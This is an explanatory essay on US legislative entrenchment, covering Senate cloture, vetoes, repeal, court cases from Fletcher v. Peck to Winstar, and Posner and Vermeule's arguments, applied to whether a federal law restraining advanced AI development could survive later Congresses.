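# Legislative entrenchment, Senate procedure and the durability of a US law restraining AI

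## How a federal law is made, changed and repealed

Legislative entrenchment means making a law harder for a later legislature to change than an ordinary law. It is an old subject in constitutional theory, and it now matters for AI policy in the United States because some members of Congress want legal limits on developing or deploying advanced AI, such as a ban, a pause or a licensing requirement. Such a law would have to survive elections, changes of party and presidents who dislike it. How well it could do so depends first on how federal laws are made and what it takes to repeal them.

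### Passing a bill

Congress has two chambers. The House of Representatives has 435 members, who all face election every two years. The Senate has 100 members, who serve six-year terms, and about a third of the seats are up for election every two years. Committees in both chambers receive far more bills than they can consider, and each committee's chair decides which ones get a hearing or a vote.

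Both chambers must approve identical text. If their versions differ, they can send amendments back and forth until one accepts the other's, or appoint a conference committee, a temporary group from both chambers that negotiates a compromise. The finished bill goes to the president, who has ten days, not counting Sundays, to act. The bill becomes law if the president signs it. It also becomes law if the president does nothing, unless Congress adjourns before the ten days are up. A veto sends the bill back to Congress, where it becomes law only if two thirds of those voting in each chamber vote to override. Because overrides are rare, Congress usually has to accommodate the president's position earlier in the process, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), a guide by Congress's nonpartisan research staff.

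In the House, a majority can move a bill fairly quickly. The Senate is slower because its rules give a simple majority no way to end debate on most questions. A senator who has the floor may usually speak for as long as he or she likes, and then another may take over. To filibuster is to block a vote by refusing to let debate end. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that opponents of most bills have at least two chances to filibuster, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. Often the threat of a filibuster is enough to keep the majority leader from calling up the bill.

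Cloture is the Senate vote that ends debate. Sixteen senators must sign a motion, and the vote normally takes place on the second day of session after that. Cloture requires three fifths of the whole Senate, or 60 senators if no seats are vacant. Debate can then continue for at most 30 more hours, after which the bill needs only a simple majority to pass. Opponents can therefore block a final vote on a bill that 55 senators support. The Senate set the 60-vote threshold in its own rules in 1975, according to Brookings' *What is the Senate filibuster*. Nominations and certain budget bills are exempt from it.

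The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will face these thresholds. Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats, counting two independents who caucus with them, and an estimated 259 House seats. President Trump can veto bills until January 2029. In *Democrats Have 56 Senate Seats. Is That Enough?*, Stevenson (2026) calculated how many Republicans the Democrats would need for cloture and for a veto override. The table adds the ordinary votes on passage and assumes that every member votes.

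| Step | Votes needed | Democratic seats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| House passage | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| Senate cloture | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Senate passage | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| House override of a veto | 290 | 259 | 31 |
| Senate override of a veto | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If a bill can win four Republican senators, winning eleven may be easier than it seems. Sarah Binder, a political scientist who studies the filibuster, told Stevenson that few senators are near the ideological center, so a bill rewritten to win four Republicans might change enough to win a dozen or more. Philip Wallach of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, who like Binder was not discussing AI, thought that coalitions large enough to override a veto were no longer inconceivable, particularly on bills that return power from the president to Congress.

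### Repealing a law

To repeal a statute, Congress must pass another law. Both chambers must pass the repeal bill in identical words, and it may face a filibuster in the Senate and a presidential veto.

Congress could once cancel some executive decisions without passing a new law. Hundreds of statutes contained a legislative veto, a provision that let one chamber, both, or even a committee do this. In one case, an immigration judge suspended the deportation of Jagdish Rai Chadha, who had overstayed a student visa, and the House, acting alone, reversed the suspension. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that the House had altered a person's legal rights, which requires the approval of both chambers and presentment to the president. Under the same opinion, repealing a statute must follow the procedure for enacting one, as Legis1, a news service that covers Congress, notes.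 Three years later the Court added that once Congress has passed a law, it can control how the executive carries it out only indirectly, by passing another. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) traces both rulings. Under them, the House could not cancel an AI restraint by its own vote, and Congress could not use a simple resolution to overrule a president who enforced the restraint weakly.

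The steps that make a law hard to pass also make it hard to repeal. A majority in either chamber can stop a repeal. So can 41 senators who refuse cloture, if the bill needs it. If the president vetoes the repeal, 34 senators or 146 representatives are enough to sustain the veto, assuming that everyone votes. Introducing a repeal bill is easy by comparison. According to Legis1, the Congressional Research Service counted at least 18 House bills in the Congress of 2023 to 2025 that explicitly sought to repeal a federal statute. One of them targeted the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 while President Biden, who had signed that act, could still veto a repeal.

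Supporters of an existing statute also have the advantage of not having to act, because a statute stays in force until Congress amends or repeals it, unless the statute itself provides otherwise. Spending bills are the main exception, since courts presume that their provisions apply only to the fiscal year they cover. Congress can also write an expiry date, or sunset clause, into any law, which shifts the burden of acting to the law's supporters. If Congress enacted a five-year pause on some kind of AI development, opponents could wait for it to expire, while supporters would need a new majority, and very likely 60 senators, to extend it.

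Repeal can be express or implied. In an express repeal, the new law identifies the old one and revokes it. Congress can also repeal a law in pieces by striking a few words from a section and inserting others, and a small edit to a definition or a threshold can remove most of the law's effect. Implied repeal happens when Congress passes a new law that conflicts with an old one but doesn't mention it. Courts are reluctant to find that this has happened. In 1987 the U.S. Supreme Court repeated that it will not do so unless Congress's intent to repeal is "clear and manifest", and it declined to read a newer sentencing provision as removing, by implication, a power judges already had.

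There are two narrow situations in which courts do accept an implied repeal, which the Congressional Research Service's *Understanding Federal Legislation* sets out:

- The two laws conflict so completely that they cannot both operate. The later one then prevails, to the extent of the conflict.
- The later law covers the whole subject of the earlier one, and Congress clearly meant it as a substitute.

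Suppose Congress required a license to train AI models above a certain size. A later act funding AI research at universities would not affect the requirement, because a university could take the money and still apply for the license. But a later act allowing anyone to train a model of any size without federal permission would override the requirement, even if the new act didn't mention the old one.

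### Formal and de facto entrenchment

Formal entrenchment is a legal provision that forbids repeal or requires more than the ordinary procedure for it. For example, a tennis club's rules might allow most decisions by majority vote but require three quarters of the members to change the annual fee. De facto entrenchment is durability that comes from procedure, politics or cost, with no legal bar to repeal. For example, a state legislature could switch driving from the right to the left by an ordinary vote, but nobody proposes it because the state would have to rebuild junctions, replace signs and retrain every driver.

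The Senate's 60-vote threshold is a form of de facto entrenchment. It slows the repeal of every statute, just as it slows the passage of every bill, and it does not come from the protected statute itself. A formally entrenched AI law would contain an entrenching clause, such as one providing that no later Congress may repeal the act except by a two-thirds vote.

### A statute compared with an executive order

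Presidents can make policy without Congress by executive order, a written instruction to the executive branch that needs only the president's signature to take effect. An order can bind private companies only through a power that the Constitution or an existing statute already gives the president. A later president can revoke the order by signing another.

For example, on October 30, 2023, President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023), on the safe, secure and trustworthy development and use of AI. Most of it gave instructions to federal agencies, but section 4.2 imposed testing and reporting requirements for AI models. The Mercatus Center, a research center at George Mason University, notes that Biden relied on the Defense Production Act for the power to impose these requirements. The act is a Cold War law that lets the president direct industry for national defense.

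President Trump revoked Biden's AI order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office and a little under fifteen months after it was issued. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) lists it among 78 orders and memoranda to be revoked. Actions that agencies had already taken under the revoked orders took longer to undo. Trump told two White House officials to review those actions and to rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate.

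Trump could not revoke the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020 by signing an order, because repealing a statute takes a new act of Congress. Congress had enacted the law on January 1, 2021, as part of a large defense bill, by overriding his veto. Biden's order appears as a note beneath the act in the U.S. Code, the official compilation of permanent federal laws. Comparing the two makes statutes look somewhat more durable than they are, because the 2020 act mainly organizes federal research and gives no company a strong reason to fight it.

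Trump issued Executive Order 14409 on AI in 2026. Some of its tasks resemble those in the order he had revoked, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The new order aims to expand voluntary oversight of advanced models but does not require licensing or approval before release. The president who takes office in January 2029 will be able to revoke it quickly.

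### What a restraint could contain, and who would care how long it lasts

A statute could go further than either order. It could ban building systems with certain abilities. It could impose a pause until a fixed date or until some condition is met, such as a finding by an expert body that developers can control the systems they build. It could require a company to get a license before training or releasing a model above some threshold. Lighter versions would require testing, incident reports or government inspection but let the company decide whether to proceed.

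These designs depend on the executive branch to different degrees. Under a licensing law, an agency has to write rules, hire staff and judge applications, and a president who dislikes the law has many chances to slow or weaken that work. A ban with criminal penalties needs less administration, though prosecutors still have to bring cases. A pause with a fixed end date expires on that date unless Congress extends it.

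Companies would care about durability because they commit money years ahead. A developer that expected repeal within two years would have reason to keep its research team and chips and to spend heavily on lobbying. One that expected the law to last fifteen years would be more likely to move the money into products that the law allows. How long companies expect the law to last therefore affects how well it works from its first day.

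A rival state that slowed its own AI programs in return for an American restraint would lose ground if the next administration dropped that restraint. Other governments have seen the United States make such reversals. It joined the Paris climate agreement under President Obama, left under Trump, rejoined under Biden and left again under Trump, and no president put the agreement to a vote in Congress. A statute would be a more credible promise, but how much more credible depends on how durable statutes are.

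### The question and the competing views

How stable a statute restraining advanced AI could be from one administration to the next depends partly on whether one Congress can bind its successors. The orthodox legal view is that it cannot, so a later Congress can repeal any statute by ordinary means. Some scholars reply that Congress should be able to bind its successors and that the usual objections are weak.

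People also disagree about why most federal laws outlast the majorities that passed them. One explanation is that the need to pass both chambers, the filibuster and the veto stop most attempts at repeal. Another is that laws survive when people and firms come to depend on them and will fight to keep them. A third view focuses on enforcement instead of repeal, because a statute that is still on the books may bind no one if the president will not enforce it.

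## The view that no Congress can bind the next

Suppose Congress bans the training of AI models above a certain size in 2027 and adds a clause that allows repeal only by a two-thirds vote in both chambers. In 2031, the House in a new Congress votes 230 to 205 to repeal the ban. The Senate agrees to end debate and passes the repeal 52 to 48, and the president signs it. On the orthodox view, the ban is over because the two-thirds clause never had legal force against a later Congress.

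The rule behind this result is that one legislature cannot limit the lawmaking power of later legislatures. Posner and Vermeule (2002), in *Legislative Entrenchment*, want to abolish the rule, but they accept that the U.S. Supreme Court regards it as a constitutional axiom and that almost all other scholars take it as given. The judges who applied it gave surprisingly few reasons, so the case for it depends partly on their decisions and partly on arguments others have made since.

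### From Blackstone to *Fletcher v. Peck*

William Blackstone, the English jurist from whose eighteenth-century *Commentaries* many early American lawyers learned the law, gave the classic statement of this view. He wrote that acts of Parliament "derogatory from the power of subsequent parliaments bind not." He reasoned that Parliament held the sovereign power and had no superior on earth, and that an earlier Parliament able to bind a later one would be its superior.

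This reasoning suits Britain better than the United States, where the Constitution limits what Congress can do. In *Temporal Limits on the Legislative Mandate* (1987), the law professor Julian Eule was startled that American writers still relied on Blackstone, and he looked for a basis for the view that would suit a country with a written constitution.

American judges had adopted the rule long before. Chief Justice John Marshall wrote in *Marbury v. Madison* (1803) that a legislature may alter an ordinary act whenever it pleases. He stated the rule more fully seven years later in *Fletcher v. Peck*, although the Court in that case struck down a later legislature's repeal of an earlier land grant.

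In 1795 the Georgia legislature sold 35 million acres, in what are now Alabama and Mississippi, to speculators at a very low price. Most of the legislators who voted for the sale had taken bribes or held stakes in the companies buying the land. Voters removed several of them, and the new legislature declared the sale void and ordered the original act burned in public. John Peck later bought some of the land and sold it to Robert Fletcher, who sued him for selling land he did not own. Both men probably wanted the Supreme Court to uphold the title, according to *Fletcher v. Peck* (2020), an account by the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts.

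Marshall, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court, accepted that one legislature cannot abridge the powers of the next. For general legislation, he wrote, this principle "can never be controverted." But Georgia had transferred land, and innocent people had since paid for it. A legislature could repeal the act that authorized the sale, but the repeal could not take the land back from them. He based this on either general principles of justice or the Contracts Clause of the Constitution, which forbids states to pass laws "impairing the obligation of contracts."

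An AI ban would be general legislation in Marshall's sense, so a later Congress could repeal it. But if the government had bought a company's chips while the ban was in force, repealing it would not undo the sale.

### A county seat, a lottery, a dam and a park

The people of Canfield, Ohio, tried to rely on Marshall's exception. In 1846 the state created Mahoning County with Canfield as its seat. Before the seat could be "permanently established" there, residents had to donate a building lot and give a bond for $5,000 toward public buildings. They did both and built a courthouse that cost more than $10,000. In 1874 the legislature voted to move the seat to Youngstown if the county's voters agreed and Youngstown's citizens put up buildings worth at least $100,000. The voters agreed, and Canfield's residents sued, arguing that the state had made a contract with them.

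Canfield lost in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Newton v. Commissioners*, a case from the term that began in October 1879. Justice Noah Swayne wrote that a state can make "no irrepealable law" on governmental subjects such as the location of its courts. Each legislature has the same power to repeal that its predecessor had to enact, and all stand on "a footing of perfect equality." Swayne thought this vital to the public welfare, because each legislature must deal with the circumstances of its own time. If Canfield were right, he added, the residents of a state capital could stop the state from ever moving it.

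Swayne also reasoned, more narrowly, that even if the state had made a contract, it had kept it. A person who moves to a town intending to stay takes up permanent residence there, and may still leave thirty years later. Ohio had likewise established the county seat at Canfield intending it to remain there, but had never promised to keep it there forever.

In *Stone v. Mississippi*, which the U.S. Supreme Court decided the same term, the state's promise was much clearer. Mississippi had chartered a lottery company for 25 years in 1867. The company paid $5,000 at the start, $1,000 a year after that, and half of one percent of its ticket receipts. A year later a convention drafted a new state constitution that banned lotteries, and in 1870 the legislature passed an act to enforce the ban. Chief Justice Morrison Waite conceded that the charter's wording was strong enough to bind the state for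 25 years if the legislature had the power to do that, but he held that it didn't have that power. "No legislature can bargain away the public health or the public morals," he wrote, and anyone who accepted a lottery charter in effect held a license that the state could withdraw.

By this reasoning, a later Congress could repeal a law that favors AI companies as well as one that restrains them. If Congress chartered a developer to train models of any size for 25 years, a later Congress could still ban that training, although the developer might have a claim for money if the government had agreed to pay for such a change.

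A general South Carolina statute came closer to a modern entrenching clause. It barred legislators from introducing a bill that granted a private privilege unless the people seeking the privilege had signed a petition and given 60 days' notice, with an announcement in a local newspaper. In 1903 the legislature authorized two named landowners to dam Kinloch Creek without following this procedure. Arthur Manigault, a neighboring rice planter, argued that this made the act invalid. In *Manigault v. Springs* (1905), the U.S. Supreme Court disagreed. Because the notice requirement came from a statute and not from the state constitution, it did not bind later legislatures, which could repeal, amend or disregard it.

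Some supporters of an AI restraint might want a similar procedure in their bill, such as a ban on voting on repeal until a scientific panel has reported on the risks and 60 days have passed. Under *Manigault*, a repeal that Congress passed without waiting for the report would still be valid.

These three cases concerned state legislatures. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932) concerned Congress itself. In 1890 Congress had created Rock Creek Park in Washington and "perpetually dedicated" the land to public enjoyment. It also charged neighboring landowners for the benefit the park brought them. When a later Congress ordered a fire engine house built in the park, some of the neighbors sued. They said they had paid for a permanent park and that the engine house would lower the value of their land.

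The lower courts blocked the building, and the Supreme Court reversed them. Justice Harlan Stone wrote that the dedication "expressed no more than the will of a particular Congress," which does not bind later ones. The neighbors had paid for the ordinary advantages of living near a park, which were worth something even without a guarantee that it would last. He reasoned that if everyone who gained from a government policy acquired a right to its continuation, government would use up its powers by exercising them. Similarly, a company that sold safety tests to AI developers might lose most of its business if Congress repealed a testing requirement, but that loss alone would give it no constitutional claim.

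These decisions give the rule limited support, because in none of them had the earlier legislature written a clause that forbade repeal or required a larger majority for it. The Court could have decided *Newton* entirely on the meaning of "permanently established." In *Reichelderfer* it found that Congress had not purported to give up its power to change the park's use. Mississippi's lottery company faced a new constitution as well as a new statute. Eule, who supports the rule, complained that the Court had invoked it without any real analysis. The decisions also all concern statutes. Some critics of the filibuster want courts to apply the rule to a chamber's own rules of debate, but no court has done so, according to *Entrenchment Reconsidered (Part I)* on the congressional law blog Point of Order.

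Cases are scarce because legislators rarely try to entrench anything. Most understand that their authority is temporary, as Eule (1992) points out in *Temporal Limits on Lawmaking Powers*. When they do try, their successors usually find a way around the restriction or ignore it, expecting that no court will stop them. The few cases that exist all weigh against entrenchment, and *Manigault* in particular leaves little room for a two-thirds clause. A lawyer defending such a clause in an AI statute would have no Supreme Court decision to cite in its favor.

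### Reasons for leaving later majorities free

The argument with the firmest basis in the Constitution's text starts from Article I, which has no separate procedure for repeals. The repeal bill in the 2031 example met every condition in the Constitution, so it could fail only because an earlier Congress had added a condition of its own. Eule observes that the president would also lose power, because the signature that ordinarily makes a bill law would no longer be enough.

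The Constitution requires supermajorities for certain decisions, including convicting an official after impeachment, expelling a member of Congress, overriding a veto, approving a treaty and proposing a constitutional amendment. It does not require one to pass or repeal an ordinary law. This omission was at least partly deliberate, since the delegates to the 1787 convention voted down proposals to require two thirds for laws on commerce and navigation. Congress would probably rely on its power over commerce to regulate AI companies, so a two-thirds clause in an AI act would closely resemble what the delegates rejected.

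The argument is incomplete because Article I settles when a bill has become law but contains no express rule for choosing between two valid laws that conflict, a point Posner and Vermeule emphasize. Paul Kahn, a law professor whom Eule cites, made the related point in 1986 that showing Congress cannot break the Constitution's explicit commands does not by itself show that it cannot limit its own future lawmaking on matters the Constitution does not address.

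Another argument rests on Article V, which lets Americans put a decision beyond the reach of ordinary majorities by amending the Constitution, but makes amendment difficult. An amendment proposed by Congress needs a two-thirds vote in each chamber and ratification by three quarters of the states, currently 38. If a bare majority in Congress could entrench a statute, it would gain much of the benefit of an amendment without meeting either requirement.

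An entrenched statute would differ from a constitutional amendment because Congress could not use it to authorize something the Constitution forbids, and a real amendment could overturn it. Article V alone therefore does not settle whether Congress can entrench a statute, but it does show how odd the results could be. If a clause forbade repeal of an AI ban by any vote, only a constitutional amendment could end the ban, so 218 representatives, 51 senators and a president could leave their successors needing the consent of 38 states.

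Eule's own argument treats legislators as agents of the people, who hold all public power in the United States and lend some of it to representatives. An agent's authority can be limited in time as well as in subject, and the Constitution limits legislators' authority in time by fixing the terms of representatives and senators. Eule concludes that members of Congress cannot extend their terms or their binding influence past the periods the Constitution sets.

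In 1694 the English Parliament limited its own term to three years. In 1716 members of the British Parliament feared that an election would hurt the ruling party, so they extended the sitting Parliament's term to seven years. This was lawful under parliamentary supremacy, but nobody thinks Congress could do the same. Eule thinks entrenchment breaches the principle that prevents Congress from extending its own term. He argues that elections would be futile if voters could replace their representatives but remain bound by the old ones' policies.

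There are some fairly obvious objections to this, and Eule anticipated several:

- **Ordinary laws also outlast the people who pass them.** Eule answers that they survive because later legislators acquiesce. That is a strained description of a Congress in which majorities want to repeal an AI law and the president vetoes every attempt. A better answer is that the veto comes from the Constitution and the current president, and not from the Congress that passed the law.
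- **Agents often make commitments that last longer than their jobs.** A company's board can sign a twenty-year lease that binds later boards. Eule replies that it can do this only because the shareholders allow it, and that Article I should be read as the people's decision not to allow it. But Article I only fixes the length of terms, so this is an inference about what the terms are for.
- **The Constitution itself binds later generations.** Eule's answer is that the people adopted it through specially elected conventions, while Congress is only their agent. He admits that this leaves a hard problem open. Noah Webster, who later compiled the dictionary, pointed out in the 1780s that conventions consisted largely of the same men as legislatures and were no wiser.

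Swayne relied in *Newton* on the equality of successive majorities, a principle that does not depend on the theory of agency. The nineteenth-century scholar Thomas Cooley warned that if one legislature could restrict its successors, each could remove another subject from their control until nothing was left. If every Congress could bind the next, all would have the same power on paper, but in practice the rule would favor whichever Congress reached a subject first, and that Congress would often know the least about it. Congress passed the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act almost two years before the release of ChatGPT. If it had also fixed the rules for commercial AI and required a two-thirds vote to change them, the Congress of 2027 would be working under limits set by people who had never seen the systems it has to regulate.

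The rule that no Congress can bind the next is awkward for supporters of a law restraining AI, who fear that a later Congress will be careless or captured by industry. It exposes their law to repeal, but it also leaves Congress free to strengthen the law, or to pass one after years of inaction.

### When a new statute contradicts an old one

A court would seldom need to strike down an entrenching clause. It could instead apply the later-in-time rule, under which the newer of two conflicting statutes prevails, as in an implied repeal. Posner and Vermeule describe this rule as a corollary of the principle that no Congress can bind its successors.

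In the example of the 2027 ban, the Congress of 2031 might pass an act that allowed larger models without formally repealing the ban. If a prosecutor then charged a company under the ban, the company would cite the new act. If the court could not reconcile the two, it would apply the newer one. The two-thirds clause would not change this result, because it is only another provision of the older statute and would also give way to the new act. The new Congress would not have to repeal the clause before changing the ban.

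In *The Federalist* No. 78, Alexander Hamilton explained why courts prefer the newer of two conflicting laws. When both have equal authority, he wrote, courts thought it reasonable to follow the last indication of the legislature's will. A law of superior authority prevails regardless of which came first, so an old provision of the Constitution overrides a new statute.

Hamilton also called the preference for the later of two conflicting statutes a "mere rule of construction," a guide for reading statutes. Modern courts treat it as a limit on Congress's power. Congress could perhaps displace a mere guide with a sufficiently clear clause, but it cannot remove a later Congress's power to change the law. An express-reference clause, for example, says that a later law changes the current one only if the later law names it or expressly says that it does so. Even this clause cannot stop a later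 Congress that makes its contrary meaning plain.

### Statutes that override treaties

A treaty would not get around the problem, because in American courts it ranks no higher than a federal statute. The Supreme Court established this in three cases in the 1880s. The rule applies even though approving a treaty takes the votes of two thirds of the senators present and the Constitution makes treaties part of the supreme law of the land.

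The *Head Money Cases* (1884) concerned a tax on shipowners of fifty cents for each foreign passenger they landed. The shipowners argued that the tax violated treaties with friendly nations. The Court answered that Congress can modify or repeal a treaty, so far as it operates as domestic law, as it can any other law. The Court described a treaty as mainly a compact between nations, whose enforcement depends on their interest and honor.

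In *Whitney v. Robertson* (1888), importers of sugar from the Dominican Republic objected to paying duty when Hawaiian sugar entered free. They relied on a treaty promising that Dominican goods would be treated as well as any other country's. The Court doubted that the promise applied here, but held that even if it did, a later tariff act would override it. The Court put treaties and statutes on the same footing and said that the more recent would control if the treaty was self-executing, meaning that courts could apply it without further legislation.

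*Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889) shows how harsh the rule can be. Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese laborer, had lived in San Francisco for about twelve years when he left to visit China in 1887 with a government certificate that entitled him to return. While he was on his way back, Congress canceled all such certificates, and officials refused to let him land. The Court agreed that the new act violated treaties with China but upheld it because "the last expression of the sovereign will must control," a line that Posner and Vermeule quote.

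If the United States and several other countries agreed by treaty to limit the size of AI training runs, a later Congress could still pass an ordinary statute allowing larger runs, and American courts would apply the statute. If the treaty was not self-executing, Congress would have had to pass a law to carry it out, and a later Congress could repeal that law like any other.

The obligation to the other countries would remain, because a government cannot use its own domestic law to excuse a breach of a treaty. In *Whitney*, the Court noted that a dissatisfied country could take its complaint to the president and do whatever else it thought necessary to protect its interests. Other governments might protest, impose trade penalties or resume large training runs of their own. A treaty can therefore discourage the United States from abandoning an AI restraint, particularly if American leaders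 worry about how rivals would respond, but it gives US courts no ground for refusing to enforce the later statute.

### Paying for a change of law

Contracts are the main qualification to the orthodox rule. The government can promise to compensate someone if it changes the law. Congress can still change the law, but the government then owes the compensation.

This obligation has different sources for the states and the federal government. For states, it can come from the Contracts Clause. When New York and New Jersey issued bonds in 1962, they promised investors not to spend certain toll revenues on railroads. They repealed the promise in 1974 to get more money for public transport, and in 1977 the Supreme Court held New Jersey's repeal unconstitutional. Justice William Brennan objected in dissent that politicians could now lock in their policies by writing them into contracts. By 1992, according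 to Eule, no court had enforced another such commitment against an unwilling legislature.

The Contracts Clause does not apply to Congress, because it appears in a list of things that "No State shall" do. Some accounts miss this. Posner and Vermeule, for example, say in a footnote that the leading federal case, *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), was about a violation of the clause, but it was about damages for breach of contract.

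*Winstar* arose from the collapse of hundreds of savings and loan associations, or thrifts, in the 1980s. The federal fund that insured their deposits lacked the money to pay off all the depositors, so regulators encouraged healthy thrifts and outside investors to take over failing ones. A buyer took on debts larger than the assets it received. To make this attractive, regulators agreed that the buyer could treat the shortfall as an asset, known as supervisory goodwill, and count it toward its legally required capital. In 1989 Congress tightened the rules and largely ended this treatment. Three thrifts that had relied on it fell out of compliance. Regulators seized two, and the third survived by raising private capital.

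Seven of the nine justices agreed that the government had broken its contracts and was liable for damages. Justice David Souter, in the lead opinion, drew on Blackstone and *Fletcher* and accepted that one Congress cannot bind another. He thought the contracts were consistent with this principle because the regulators had promised that the government would bear the loss if the capital rules changed, not that Congress would leave them alone. Congress was free to pass the 1989 act, which stayed in force, and the thrifts could seek money for what it had cost them.

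Congress could use the same method to support an AI restraint. If it wanted companies to build equipment that lets inspectors check what a data center is being used for, investors might hesitate, since a later Congress could end the inspections and leave the equipment worthless. The government could agree by contract to cover the companies' losses if the program ended within fifteen years. Unlike the landowners beside Rock Creek Park, the companies would then have an enforceable claim, and a Congress that wanted to end inspections would have to consider the cost of compensating them.

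Such contracts would need careful drafting. Courts are reluctant to find that a government has promised to give up part of its power, and they read ambiguous wording in its favor. The government also has a defense when a general public law happens to prevent it from performing a contract. Souter rejected that defense in *Winstar*, partly because the 1989 act had the substantial effect of releasing the government from its own promises. A contract that plainly stated what the government would pay after a change of law would be much safer than one that merely described the existing rules.

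Even a well-drafted contract would deter repeal only if the sum mattered to Congress. A few billion dollars, though a lot to an equipment maker, is little in a federal budget of several trillion. Damages for a breach would normally come from the Judgment Fund, a standing appropriation for court awards against the United States, so the members who voted for repeal might never have to vote to pay them. Promising very large sums would deter repeal more, but such promises would be harder to get through Congress and would leave taxpayers with the cost if the restraint turned out to be a mistake.

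## The view that Congress should be able to bind its successors

If the two-thirds clause in the 2027 AI ban had legal force, the 2031 attempt to repeal it would fail, because 230 representatives and 52 senators voted for repeal and the clause required 290 and 67. The ban would stay in force even though the president and majorities in both chambers wanted to end it.

Posner and Vermeule, law professors at the University of Chicago when they wrote their 2002 essay, think Congress should be able to bind later Congresses on any subject within its powers, provided that the law breaks no other constitutional limit, such as the protection of free speech. They accept that courts could presume a statute is open to ordinary repeal unless it provides otherwise.

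### Bicycles in the park

Their main example is a statute with two parts, P and R. P prohibits bicycles in the park, and R prohibits Congress from repealing or amending P without a two-thirds majority in each chamber.

A later Congress with a simple majority for bicycles seems able to get around R easily. R protects P but not itself, so the majority can repeal R by an ordinary vote and then repeal P by another. One vote may be enough, because a court could treat a new law allowing bicycles as an implied repeal of R. Adding another clause to protect R would only lengthen the process, since the majority could start by repealing that clause.

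Posner and Vermeule solve this with a clause they call R*, which requires a two-thirds majority to repeal or amend either P or R* itself. A simple majority therefore can't remove the clause first and then repeal P.

R* is a reply to the claim that entrenchment is logically impossible, but it doesn't show that Congress has the power to entrench. If the Constitution gives one Congress no authority over the next, R* is as ineffective as R. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart wrote that logic does not settle whether a parliament can bind its successors. In his view, British lawyers had come to accept one arrangement and could have accepted another. Doran (2018) applies Hart's point to the United States in *Legislative Entrenchment and Federal Fiscal Policy*.

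A later majority might also leave the statute alone and get around it. Posner and Vermeule suggest several ways:

- Congress could define two-wheeled vehicles made after 1900 as "shmicycles," which P does not cover.
- It could order the park police to concentrate on littering, or fine officers $1,000 for ticketing a cyclist.
- It could give anyone fined for cycling a ten percent cut in property tax.
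- It could close the park and reopen it as a recreational area.

They don't think clever relabeling is a special problem for entrenchment. Judges already have to decide whether a state law conflicts with a federal one in substance, or whether a business deal is a disguised way of avoiding tax. If relabeling made entrenchment impossible, it would make ordinary constitutional limits impossible too.

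This answer works well for the shmicycle but less well for the order about littering. A later Congress could leave an AI ban in place but cut the budget for inspecting data centers. A court could easily recognize a large training run under a new name, but it would struggle to tell an evasive budget cut from an ordinary one. To prevent such cuts, the earlier Congress would have to entrench the inspection budget as well.

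### What Congress could do with the power

Posner and Vermeule answer the objection that no reasonable legislature would want to entrench a statute with a list of uses for entrenchment, several of which involve making promises more believable. For example, a government that needs a supermajority to repudiate its debts can borrow at a lower interest rate. An entrenched AI law would similarly reassure companies that built equipment for monitoring AI training.

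Legislators could also use entrenchment to bargain with one another. Suppose every member of Congress agrees that the country has too many military bases, but each would fight to save the one at home. They might all be better off if they agreed in advance to accept a commission's list of bases to close. Congress set up such a process in 1990. Posner and Vermeule call it a weak form of entrenchment, because a simple majority could have repealed it. Members who supported AI licensing might want a firmer bargain of the same kind if they expected to give in whenever a large employer in their state asked for an exemption.

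Entrenchment could also take a divisive question off the agenda for a time. James Madison warned Thomas Jefferson in 1790 that if laws expired at fixed intervals, people who wanted to revive them would fight those who wanted to change them. Posner and Vermeule think much the same fight happens when a simple majority can repeal a contested statute. A clause requiring a two-thirds vote for repeal would free Congress to work on other issues.

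Posner and Vermeule's argument from predictability starts from the ordinary rule that a statute lasts until Congress repeals it. This rule is a compromise between laws that expire automatically and laws that last forever, and it suits some subjects better than others. Congress already uses sunset clauses where it wants more flexibility, and Posner and Vermeule would also let it entrench laws where it wants more stability.

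The example closest to an AI restraint concerns foreign adversaries. Suppose Congress wants to convince them that the United States will build a stronger military. It could pass a large military budget with a rule that no later Congress may reduce it without a two-thirds vote. Or it could station troops abroad, knowing that withdrawing them would hurt a later government politically. Later majorities might dislike both but prefer the budget, and a current majority determined to send one signal or the other can choose the entrenched budget only if it has the power to entrench.

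An AI restraint could involve a similar choice. To persuade a rival government that an American limit on training runs would last, Congress could order companies to dismantle data centers that would take years to rebuild. Or it could leave them standing and require a two-thirds vote to repeal the limit. A later Congress that regretted the limit would much rather face the voting requirement than the loss of the data centers.

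The argument works better for AI than for the military in one respect. The Constitution forbids Congress to appropriate money for an army more than two years at a time, so a rule protecting the army's budget for longer would probably be invalid for that reason alone. No comparable limit applies to laws that regulate companies. However, the rival government would have to believe that later American politicians would obey the clause. It could verify that a data center was gone, but to rely on the clause it would have to predict how Congress and the courts would treat something new to American law.

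### Sunset clauses and gravel paths

Much of the essay compares entrenchment with things Congress already does. Posner and Vermeule call sunset clauses the mirror image of entrenchment, since an entrenching clause stops a later Congress from ending a law by repealing it, while a sunset clause stops a later Congress from keeping a law by doing nothing. In both cases an earlier Congress decides what effect a later one's action or inaction will have, yet nobody thinks sunset clauses are unconstitutional.

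The obvious reply is that a later majority can renew an expiring law by the ordinary procedure but cannot use that procedure to repeal a law protected by a two-thirds clause. Posner and Vermeule answer that this assumes a later majority has a right to get what it wants by passing a law, which is the point in dispute. That may be logically fair, but the practical difference is large. Supporters of an expired AI pause could revive it with 218 representatives, 60 senators and the president, whereas opponents of an entrenched pause would need 290 representatives and 67 senators to repeal it, even if the president agreed with them.

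Posner and Vermeule also imagine a Congress that keeps bicycles out by replacing the park's smooth concrete paths with gravel. A later majority wants cyclists back and is legally free to repave the paths, but it won't pay for new concrete, so the earlier Congress still gets its way. They ask why a Congress that may obstruct its successors by changing the physical environment may not also do so by changing the institutional one.

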